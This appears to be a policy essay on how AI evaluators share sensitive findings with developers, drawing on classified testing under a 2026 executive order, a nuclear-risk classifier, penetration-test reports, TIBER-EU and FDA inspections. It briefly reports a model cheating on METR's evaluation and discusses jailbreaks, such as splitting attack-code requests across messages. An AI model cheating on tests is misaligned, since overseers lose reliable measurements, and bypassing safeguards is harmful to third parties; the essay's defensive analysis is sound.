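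Advance knowledge can make a guard force look much better without making the site any safer, because real attackers won't reveal their plans beforehand. But the same simulations could have been very useful to the guards after the exercise, since they showed which attacks were likely to succeed. The guards could have worked on those weaknesses and then faced new scenarios.

Y-12 also shows the risk of relying on a tester's secrecy without checking it. The site could compare the result with the simulations' prediction, and the surprising wins were a reason to investigate. An AI institute could similarly predict a model's score from its performance on other tests. A much higher score than predicted may reflect real progress, but it is also a reason to check who has seen the questions.

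### When secrecy helped, and when it left people guessing

The EPA's secrecy worked partly because it was narrow. Manufacturers didn't know how the agency would drive their cars, but they knew the emissions limits and that they had to meet them in normal use. An honest manufacturer could comply without knowing the route. Similarly, the IIHS could perhaps have given manufacturers a reason to strengthen both sides of each car by choosing at random which side to crash.

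The EPA could also keep a car off the market. A secret test that carries no serious consequence may have no more effect than secret patrols have on Lazear's £30 driver, who knows the average fine is too small to worry about.

The Fed used to keep its stress-test models secret. This probably prevented some gaming, but it also left banks guessing about the standard they had to meet. A bank couldn't work out how much capital a new line of business would require, and it had little chance to challenge a model it thought was wrong.

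Much of what AI companies asked for in February 2024 resembles the banks' complaint, because it concerned the rules of testing rather than the test questions.

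## Classified tests and findings too dangerous to share

An evaluator that hides its test questions can usually still tell the developer most of what it found. But in national-security testing, the findings themselves may be classified or hazardous, so the evaluator may be unable to share them even with a developer it trusts.

### Why an evaluator may have to hold back findings

Suppose a government team tests whether a new model can break into a water plant's control system. The model gets in through a software flaw that an intelligence agency discovered and the manufacturer hasn't fixed. The full transcript would be very useful to the model's developer, but it would also reveal the flaw and the agency's knowledge of it. If that knowledge is classified, the team can't legally show the transcript to anyone without a security clearance (official permission to see government secrets).

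The test method can be as sensitive as the result. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises secret testing on several grounds, but accepts that classifying a hacking test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

Unclassified findings can be dangerous too. A working jailbreak helps attackers until the developer repairs the safeguards. The anthrax recipe that British testers extracted from a chatbot would stay dangerous for much longer, because repairing the chatbot doesn't make the recipe less useful. An evaluator can leave the recipe out of its report, since engineers mainly need the prompts and settings. But anyone who obtains the prompts before the repair can use them to produce the recipe again.

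Research can be dangerous before it is finished. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal it.

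Any written finding can be stolen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Sending a report to a developer creates another copy to steal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists accidental exposure and stolen credentials among the risks of giving private evaluators access to a model. Both could also expose a report that a government sends to a developer.

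### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its testing provisions cover hacking ability, but not biology or a model's behaviour. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which sets out this process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
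2. They set a threshold on the benchmark, above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". These are organisations that get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.
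5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define this phrase, set a deadline for sharing results, or provide a procedure for disputing them. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't use the order to demand the results in court.

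Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. Models that solve 61 and 95 tasks are both covered, so a developer told only that its model is covered doesn't know how far over the threshold it is, or which skills put it there. For 61 successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 70%, so a different set of equally hard tasks could easily have produced the opposite result.

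The public can't see the threshold either, because it is classified along with the benchmark, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The developer can still act on the label, for example by restricting who can use the model or strengthening all its safeguards against hacking. But it can't tell whether a narrower measure would be enough.

A bare verdict protects the benchmark, though less well if a company requests verdicts on many versions of a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This may have limited repeated requests, but it also leaves developers less time to fix any problems the government finds.

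### How voluntary the process is

The order's section on testing cannot be used to require licensing or approval of new models. According to PBS, the White House also wrote on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

But the government has other powers, such as export controls. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used these controls in a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the government. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and it waited for the administration's approval before making the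 model widely available.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the process is voluntary in name only. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called it a "de facto licensing regime". The NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, according to a summary of VandeHei's article by interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

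Export controls are separate from the order, so companies may feel unable to refuse even if the order is formally voluntary. A company whose launch may depend on a secret verdict has good reason to ask how officials reached it, even without the bills that would let the government openly block a release.

### What is known of the framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. It went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August and doesn't plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings.

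According to Axios's sources, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

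Employees would also have limited access during the review. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If the limit applies to the engineers who work on safeguards, they may be unable to reproduce or fix a fault during those 30 days, and much of the benefit of testing before release would be lost.

The NSA has a key role in the programme and wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director didn't name the participating companies. The order doesn't specify what a developer receives when the review ends, and the people who described the framework to reporters didn't mention it.

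Civilian testing has also become more secretive. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt can't have been complete, because CAISI and the British institute published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

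### The lawsuit over the documents

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the programme. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Protect Democracy argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method, and that the government has already shown the framework to private companies. A White House official had also implied that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that this status didn't oblige the government to "broadcast" it.

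Officials blacked out nearly everything of interest in the 132 pages first released in September, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

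In a letter of 30 October, the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index:

| Record | Length | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice |
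| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | The confidentiality of internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, though he or she may have been speaking loosely. The government withheld the partners' names partly for commercial reasons, because it derived them from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

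### How much needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Its tasks may contain real software flaws, and a hostile government could study them to learn what American defenders miss. Publishing the threshold would also let developers aim to score just below it.

The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules of the process, such as how long a review lasts and what a developer gets at the end. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), the reasons for not publishing the framework include national security and ongoing changes to the document. The second reason isn't very convincing, since agencies often publish drafts and amend rules later. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to release the framework.

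Hickok objects that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's auditors a role. Hickok also points out that developers without security clearances might not learn how their own models did.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, on its reading of the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same administration.

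METR's trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol showed that mistakes are a realistic worry. A developer that saw only the label from a classified benchmark would have no way to notice a similar problem.

The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

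This would add some time and cost. The centres also have contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency they were checking. But a second team could still rerun the scoring and find a broken task without anyone publishing the benchmark.

### How nuclear officials shared what they knew

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. It then gave the company a list of risk indicators, which is more useful to a developer than a label. The indicators help to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic reports that the NNSA developed the list at a classification level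 that allowed the company to see it.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. To test it, the company started with example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

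The NNSA therefore shared the indicators, some example prompts and its feedback on the results. It withheld classified information, which presumably included details of what its testers got out of Claude and the weapons knowledge behind the indicators. Anthropic could use the indicators without knowing the classified reasons for them. Anthropic also needed to keep its users' conversations private, and synthetic prompts allowed the two sides to test the classifier without sharing them.

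### What 96% accuracy does not show

In preliminary testing, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It flagged 94.8% of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts it missed, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. A set of 300 would contain about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier would have missed about 11, and 81 harmless ones.

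In real use, harmful conversations are much rarer. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear topics and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. One that caught 95 of the harmful conversations but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct.

The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 4.5%. When Anthropic began using the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

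The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how well the classifier works against people trying to evade it. Anthropic's red team provided some encouraging evidence, since its deliberately worrying prompts set off the classifier. But those testers didn't know it was running, so they weren't trying to get around it. The final figures are also probably too high if Anthropic calculated them on prompts it had already used to refine the classifier.

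The most serious limitation is that the classifier might miss any dangerous topic the NNSA left off the list because naming it would reveal a secret. Synthetic prompts based on the NNSA's unclassified examples wouldn't expose the gap. Only people with access to the classified information could check for this. They could run secret prompts through the finished classifier and tell Anthropic whether it passed.

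Anthropic planned to share the approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The approach should work best where a company needs to recognise dangerous requests, but it may work less well for hacking, because many harmful requests look like ordinary programming.

### Other ways to share a sensitive finding

An evaluator has several other ways to pass on part of a secret or hazardous finding.

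| Method | What the developer gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared company staff | The full finding, including classified parts | They can't explain it to colleagues without clearance |
| Reading room | The full report, but no copy to take away | Engineers can't work on it alongside their own systems |
| Secure transfer | A hazardous but unclassified report, encrypted and sent to named people | It is only as safe as the developer's computers |
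| Sanitised summary | The weakness and its severity, without the dangerous details | Engineers may be unable to reproduce the failure |

In the water-plant example, a cleared engineer could read the whole transcript and learn which commands a filter should block. But adding those commands to the company's ordinary code could reveal the flaw, so an official would have to approve the change first. Small developers may have no cleared staff, and employees who aren't US citizens generally can't get a US clearance.

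A reading room is more useful for making decisions than for making repairs. An executive with the right clearance could read the report for an hour and then decide whether to delay the launch, but an engineer who had to repair the filter from memory would probably get some details wrong.

Secure transfer suits most new jailbreaks, which are dangerous but usually not classified. Hurel and colleagues base their recommended controls on principles such as need-to-know access, sharing as little data as possible, and time limits. For example, an institute could name five engineers who may open a report, leave out the model's harmful answers, and end the engineers' access after the retest.

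Evaluators can share a sanitised summary with everyone who needs it. In the water-plant case, it might read, "The model can find and exploit unrepaired flaws in industrial control software without human help. Severity: high." The developer could then restrict that kind of work to approved customers. After the encryption discussions, the NSA similarly issued a public warning and guidelines. Organisations can upgrade their encryption without learning the mathematics that worried the agency.

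Officials might remove too much from the report without the developer being able to tell. To guard against this, one of the developer's employees with a security clearance could read the full report in a reading room and confirm that the summary is fair. Other engineers could use the summary to fix the model, and the government could retest it with secret items and report only whether it passed.

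Evaluators can also design tests so that fewer findings are secret. The team testing the water plant could build a dummy control system with an invented flaw and send the developer the full transcript. An invented flaw may be easier or harder to exploit than a real one, so the team would still need a small classified test to check that a real flaw gives similar results.

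## How penetration testers report what they find

In a penetration test, an organisation authorises testers, usually for a fee, to break into its systems with the methods real attackers use. The testers then explain how they got in so that the organisation can fix the weaknesses. A red team that attacks a model's safeguards does a similar job, but penetration testers have had decades longer to work out what belongs in a report and who should read it.

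### What the report contains

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes how penetration testing works. The testers and the organisation first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, when, and how. The testers then look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, often combining several that would achieve little alone, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. They log what they do, partly so that the organisation can tell the test apart from a real attack.

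Testers report urgent findings before the final report. If they gain administrator rights on a critical system, for example, they should immediately tell a contact the two sides named in advance.

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting* guidelines, written by security practitioners, divide the final report in two. Managers get an executive summary with the purpose of the test, the overall risk, the main causes and a prioritised plan of repairs. Engineers get a technical report that covers the scope, the methods and each attack in detail. It also lists the machines the testers failed to break into and the defences that worked, so the organisation knows what to keep.

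Suppose testers find that a small bank has left a default password on its website. Their entry in the technical report might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the bank's engineers read |
|---|---|
| Finding | The website for business customers accepts the supplier's default administrator password. |
| Severity | 9.1 out of 10 (critical) |
| Evidence | A screenshot of the administrator's page, with the time and the number of customer records on view |
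| Reproduction steps | Open the administrator's login page from any internet connection. Enter the username and password printed in the supplier's manual. |
| Cause | Nobody checks new systems for default passwords before launch. |
| Advice | Change the password today. Add a password check to the launch procedure. |

The summary for managers might say only that outsiders could read and change customer records, that the bank can close this gap within a day, and that it needs a better launch procedure to avoid similar gaps.

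The entry lists the cause separately because fixing a flaw can leave its cause in place. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard contrasts a missing update on one machine with the lack of a reliable process for installing updates. At the bank, changing the password closes this gap, but the next website may launch with the same fault. An AI institute can often identify the weakness in a filter, but only the developer is likely to know why its own checks missed it.

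NIST warns that the details in a penetration test report would give an adversary a "blueprint and roadmap" for an attack, and recommends encrypting them and limiting who can read them. Some organisations cut off outside testers' access to the data once they have the final report. An AI institute would struggle to accept that condition, because it needs its record of the attacks for a retest.

### What a severity score measures

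Many reports rate findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its version 3.1 combines how easy a weakness is to exploit with how much damage an attacker could do. Version 4.0, published in 2023, works out the score differently, but the older formula makes the reasoning easier to follow. When the damage stays within the vulnerable system, the score is the sum of these two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

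exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user involvement

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (someone reads data they shouldn't), integrity (someone changes it) and availability (the system stops working). The tester chooses a category for each factor, and the standard supplies the number.

Anyone can attack the bank's website over the internet (0.85). The attack needs no special conditions (0.77), no existing account (0.85) and no mistake by a victim (0.85), so the exploitability score is about 3.9. An intruder could read and change all the records (0.56 each), but we assume they couldn't take the site offline (0), so the impact score is about 5.2. The total of 9.06 rounds up to 9.1, which is critical (9 or more). If the attacker needed an ordinary customer account first, the score would fall to 8.1, which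 is high.

The exploitability half of the formula still makes sense for the invented chatbot that wrote attack code when the testers split the task across four messages, because the attack works over the internet and needs only an ordinary account. But nobody has stolen or changed the company's data, and the chatbot is still running, so a strict scorer would enter zero for all three kinds of damage. CVSS would then give the weakness a score of 0. A more generous scorer might count the bypass as a small loss of integrity (0.22), for a score of 4.3, or medium.

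A jailbreak would get the same CVSS score whether the chatbot wrote attack code or a rude poem. CVSS measures damage to the vulnerable system, but a jailbreak mostly endangers people outside it. The score also leaves out how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how often it succeeds, how long it took to find, whether it makes the model's answers worse, and whether the company would have caught the user. CVSS is better suited to ordinary software flaws in the product around a model.

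An evaluator could instead give a rough label with its reasons, such as "High: produced working attack code in 7 of 10 tries, needs no expertise to repeat, and set off no alerts." The developer can dispute any of these reasons more easily than a single number. A label also depends on where people use the model. The same jailbreak matters more in an agent that can run code on the internet than in a chatbot that only writes text.

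### Compulsory tests for European banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some of the European Union's most important banks, insurers, exchanges and payment companies to undergo "threat-led" penetration tests, which are based on intelligence about the attackers each firm is likely to face. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details. The rules follow TIBER-EU, a testing framework hosted by the European Central Bank (ECB), and firms can also use the framework as a handbook for the compulsory tests.

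The testers attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small "control team" inside the firm knows about it. The firm's defenders aren't told until the attack phase is over, because they would be unusually alert if they knew. They then get a full explanation of what the testers did.

| Reader | What they receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | The testers' full report | 4 weeks after the attack phase ends |
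| Defenders | The same report, then a replay of the attack | Report without undue delay, replay within 10 weeks of the end of the attack phase |
| The authority's test managers | The same report, without sensitive details if they prefer | Without undue delay |
| The authority | A summary of the findings and a repair plan | 8 weeks after it confirms that the reports are complete |
| Other authorities | The attestation, and in some cases the summary and plan | After the authority approves the summary and plan |

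Suppose the attack phase ends on 1 March 2027. The testers' report is due by 29 March and the replay by 10 May. If the authority then takes two weeks to check the reports, the bank has until 19 July to submit its summary and repair plan. This is slow compared with AI testing, where a whole evaluation may last two weeks. But the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) allows the control team to start repairing a critical weakness during the test, in consultation with the test managers.

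The defenders write a report too. They match each step of the attack with what they detected, include the relevant log entries and analyze why the attack succeeded. In the replay, the two teams go through the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. They also hold a "purple teaming" exercise, where the attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together and can try other attacks or return to ones the testers couldn't finish.

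Much of this would work for a jailbreak. An institute's testers could sit with the developer's engineers and repeat the attack against each layer of the safeguards, changing it slightly each time. The engineers would see which layer should have caught the attack and how far the weakness extends, which might take them days to learn from a written report. The testers should hold back a few techniques for the retest.

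In its repair plan, the bank must describe each shortcoming and its cause, the proposed repair, its priority, the expected completion date and who is responsible. It must also state the risk of leaving the fault unrepaired and, where relevant, the risk of the repair itself. An AI developer could use the entry on repair risk to explain that a stricter filter would block legitimate users.

### Separate readers for the findings and the verdict

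Firms don't pass or fail TIBER-EU tests, which the ECB describes as snapshots that help a firm learn. When the authority has approved the summary and repair plan, it signs an attestation. Under the ECB's template (*TIBER-EU*, 2025), the attestation confirms that the firm took part in a test that followed the rules. It also gives the dates, the functions tested, any planned functions that the testers didn't reach, the length of the attack phase and the documents the authority examined.

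The attestation's only verdict is on how the parties conducted the test. It leaves out the findings, so a bank whose testers reached every target could receive much the same attestation as one whose testers reached none. An authority in another country can use the attestation to recognise the test instead of requiring a new one. If the authority needs to know how the bank did, it can arrange to see the summary and repair plan.

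The detailed findings therefore go to the people who repair the systems and those who oversee the test, while other readers can rely on a much shorter document. The authority can also ask for versions that omit details such as machine names and network addresses, so there are fewer copies of those details for criminals to steal.

Under an earlier version of the framework, which TIBER-EU FR's *Closure phase* reproduces, the technical details were for the tested firm only, although the authority could look at them if necessary. The firm's board and the testing companies signed the attestation. Now the authority's test managers routinely receive the testers' report, and the authority signs the attestation itself. Outsiders probably have more reason to trust a signature from an independent authority than one from the firm or the companies it paid.

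A firm may be less open if it expects its regulator to punish what the test reveals. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities, if they have enough staff, to keep test managers from supervising the same firm during the test. This protection is limited because the firm's regulator still gets the repair plan.

An AI institute could send the full attack to the developer's safeguard engineers, a one-page summary to its executives and an attestation to customers. Other governments that must decide whether the model is dangerous would also need the summary. The attestation might read, "We tested version 3.2 of this chatbot for help with hacking from 1 to 12 March. We did not test it for biology." A company might advertise the attestation as proof of safety, so it should also state that the institute has not judged whether the model is safe.

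### Reports from people nobody hired

Independent researchers also find flaws in products that nobody asked them to test. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix, commonly about 90 days, and usually publishes the flaw afterwards. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act on the report.

Someone who finds a flaw independently needs to supply much the same detail as a hired tester. NCSC Ireland's *NCSC CVD Policy* asks people who report flaws in the Irish cyber security centre's own systems to explain as clearly as possible how to reproduce them. NCC Group, which tests other firms' security, commits in its *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to give the maker of a flawed product a draft of its technical advisory and reasonable help in understanding the flaw.

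On 2 September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute published advice on using this approach for "safeguard bypasses", a term that covers jailbreaks and similar attacks. The advice, in the AI Security Institute's post *From bugs to bypasses*, covers programmes that invite the public to report bypasses, sometimes for a reward. It builds on the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which helps organisations set up a process for reporting ordinary security flaws.

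Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the main principles for a disclosure programme. The programme needs a clear scope, so that people know what counts as a success. The developer should review its safeguards and address known weaknesses before inviting reports. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

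The two bodies also warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work. Suppose a company receives 400 reports a week and an engineer needs half an hour to check each one. Checking them all would take five engineers working full time, before anyone repairs anything. If 5% of the reports describe a new and serious bypass, finding each one takes ten hours of checking. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that developers without mature security practices might not handle reported bypasses properly.

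The burden is also growing for ordinary software. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, points to an article by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that AI models now find exploitable flaws faster than ever. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates as people disclose more flaws.

A government institute should be much easier for a developer to deal with than a crowd of strangers, because the developer already knows the testers and can trust their checks. But the institute could still overwhelm the developer with the output of an automated attack tool. It would do better to group thousands of successful prompts by vulnerability class and send a few examples of each.

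AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak. Most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and developers grade the reports by criteria that outsiders can't inspect. A government institute has a channel, but it too may disagree with the developer about how serious a finding is. The British advice did not settle how to judge a bypass's severity, especially when the finder doesn't know how people will use the model.

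### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank usually has a strong incentive to find its security flaws, because criminals who exploit them will steal from the bank or its customers. If a chatbot helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. The developer may lose money or its reputation, but it has less to gain than a bank does from finding the weakness, particularly in the week before a launch.

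The difference is one of degree, since some people in a bank don't welcome a test either. NIST notes that administrators sometimes tighten a system's settings before a test and usually restore the old ones afterwards, so it suggests not telling them in advance. An AI institute can't surprise a company that has to hand over the model for testing. But after release, it could buy ordinary accounts and check whether customers are getting the same safeguards it tested.

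Repairs to a model are also less final. Once the bank changes its default password, the old one stops working, and a tester can confirm this in a minute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so their weaknesses are harder to pinpoint, though they can be easy to exploit.

According to NIST, testers can verify a repair only by performing a "mirror copy" of the original test. An exact repeat is also necessary for a model, but a patch that blocks only the reported wording would pass it. An institute should therefore report the results of its retest rather than mark a jailbreak as closed. It could write, "Reported attack blocked on 12 March. 3 of 40 variations still work." It should also repeat the attack on each new version, since further training can bring an old weakness back.

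Penetration testers can usually share a full report without making their next test less useful, because the system will have changed and they can plan new attacks. An AI institute can likewise share its jailbreaks, but not a question bank it wants to reuse.

The standard penetration-test entry still works well for safeguard tests. Each finding should have its own evidence, reproduction steps, cause and advice, although some inspectors in other fields may not advise on repairs. Testers should still report urgent findings at once and write different versions for different readers. Replaying the test with the developer is also worth keeping for jailbreaks, but it suits behaviour tests poorly because it would show the developer which signs to train away. These norms help less with capability tests, where engineers have no vulnerability to fix.

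An attestation for a frontier model should expire sooner than one for a TIBER-EU test. TIBER-EU tests are usually three years apart, but a developer may replace its model within months. The model's attestation should name the exact version and its safeguards, and it should lapse when the developer makes a major change to either.

Publishing flaws after a deadline is the rule that needs the most change. Once most users have installed a software update, publishing the flaw it fixes does relatively little harm. But a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. The institute could send the details privately to every developer whose model is affected, and tell the public only what kind of weakness it found, how serious it was, and whether a retest confirmed the fix.

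## How inspectors and certifiers describe deficiencies

Penetration testers usually advise their clients on repairs. Inspectors who will later judge the repaired product tend to be more careful about giving such advice, and some may not give it at all. Medicines regulators, certification auditors, pilot examiners and school inspectors have all had to decide how much to tell the people they examine, and many of their decisions are in public rules and standard forms.

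### What a drug factory learns from an inspection

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines. An investigator who sees conditions that may break the law gives the factory's managers a list of observations, called Form 483, at the end of the inspection. According to the FDA, each observation should be clear, specific and significant, and investigators should note only what they saw. Investigators read out each observation and discuss it with the managers.

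FDA's *Inspectional Observations and Citations* describes a format in which the investigator lists observations in order of risk. Each one opens with a statement based on a law or regulation and then gives the specific conditions. An invented entry might read, "The firm does not clean equipment often enough to prevent contamination. On 4 May, tablet press 3 contained white residue from an earlier product, although the cleaning log listed it as clean."

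The FDA decides whether the factory broke the law only after considering the form, a longer inspection report, the evidence from the site and the company's reply. Investigators leave out of the form anything whose significance was unclear at the time, so the company has to look for related problems itself.

Companies don't have to reply, but draft guidance from the FDA (2026) recommends a written response within 15 business days. The agency plans to review a prompt reply in detail before deciding on further action, but it won't ordinarily delay a warning letter for a late one. Under the draft, an executive with the authority to carry out the company's promises should sign the response. The response should assess the risk from drugs already on sale, identify the cause of each problem, set out a repair plan with dates, and explain how the company will check that the repair worked.

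The FDA leaves the search for the cause to the company. In an example from its guidance, an investigator reports that a factory cleaned one piece of equipment improperly. The company then interviews its staff and learns that they use the same poor procedure on several other pieces. It should then investigate all of that equipment and every drug made on it. The FDA also warns companies not to stop at the most obvious cause, and suggests they ask why their quality staff missed the problem.

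A company that disputes an observation can contest the facts in its response, with data, or contact the FDA's ombudsman.

Much of this would work for a jailbreak that testers find shortly before a launch. They could give the developer a dated observation on the last day of testing without first deciding whether the model is safe to release. Fifteen business days would be too long to wait if the company launches next week, so the institute might ask for a plan within two days and a full account later. It should also warn, as the FDA does, that its list of observations is incomplete.

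### Refusal letters and the companies' own accounts

When the FDA reviews an application to sell a drug and can't approve it in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" describing the deficiencies, such as weak evidence that the drug works or a problem at the factory. The letter may also recommend ways to address them. The company can then correct them and resubmit the application.

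For many years the FDA didn't publish these letters while an application was pending, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account. FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie checked how complete those accounts were in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015). They divided 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into separate statements and looked for matches in the companies' press releases.

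The companies' press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements in the FDA's letters, or 14%, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. They matched 30 of the 191 statements about whether the drug worked and 22 of the 150 about safety. Seven letters pointed to high death rates among trial participants, but only one press release mentioned deaths, the medical journal publisher AJMC reported. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters.

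The 687 statements seem to come from all 61 letters, including those that companies never announced. If so, the press releases that companies did issue were somewhat more complete than the 14% figure suggests. Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the companies' statements were typically accurate but incomplete. When the FDA cited the study ten years later, it wrote that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons, a harsher description than Lurie's.

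A later study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), found even less disclosure. It examined 103 letters in which the FDA had refused to accept an application for review. The companies disclosed only 16 of the letters and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for refusal.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, hoping to make its decisions more predictable and to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes. But these letters concerned drugs it had since approved, and *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) points out that most were already public. The FDA made a bigger change in September, when it released 89 unpublished letters and promised to publish new ones promptly, with trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed. *Radical Transparency,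 Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) describes this as the first public access to such letters for drugs still under review or never approved.

A developer's system card is often the only public account of what an AI institute found in a model. The drug studies suggest that such accounts will be mostly accurate but leave a lot out. An institute could correct these omissions without revealing any jailbreaks, for example by publishing one line per finding with the type of weakness, its severity and whether a retest confirmed the fix.

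### Why certification auditors may not propose repairs

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the international standard for organisations that certify companies' management systems, such as those for quality or information security. Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017) reproduces its text.

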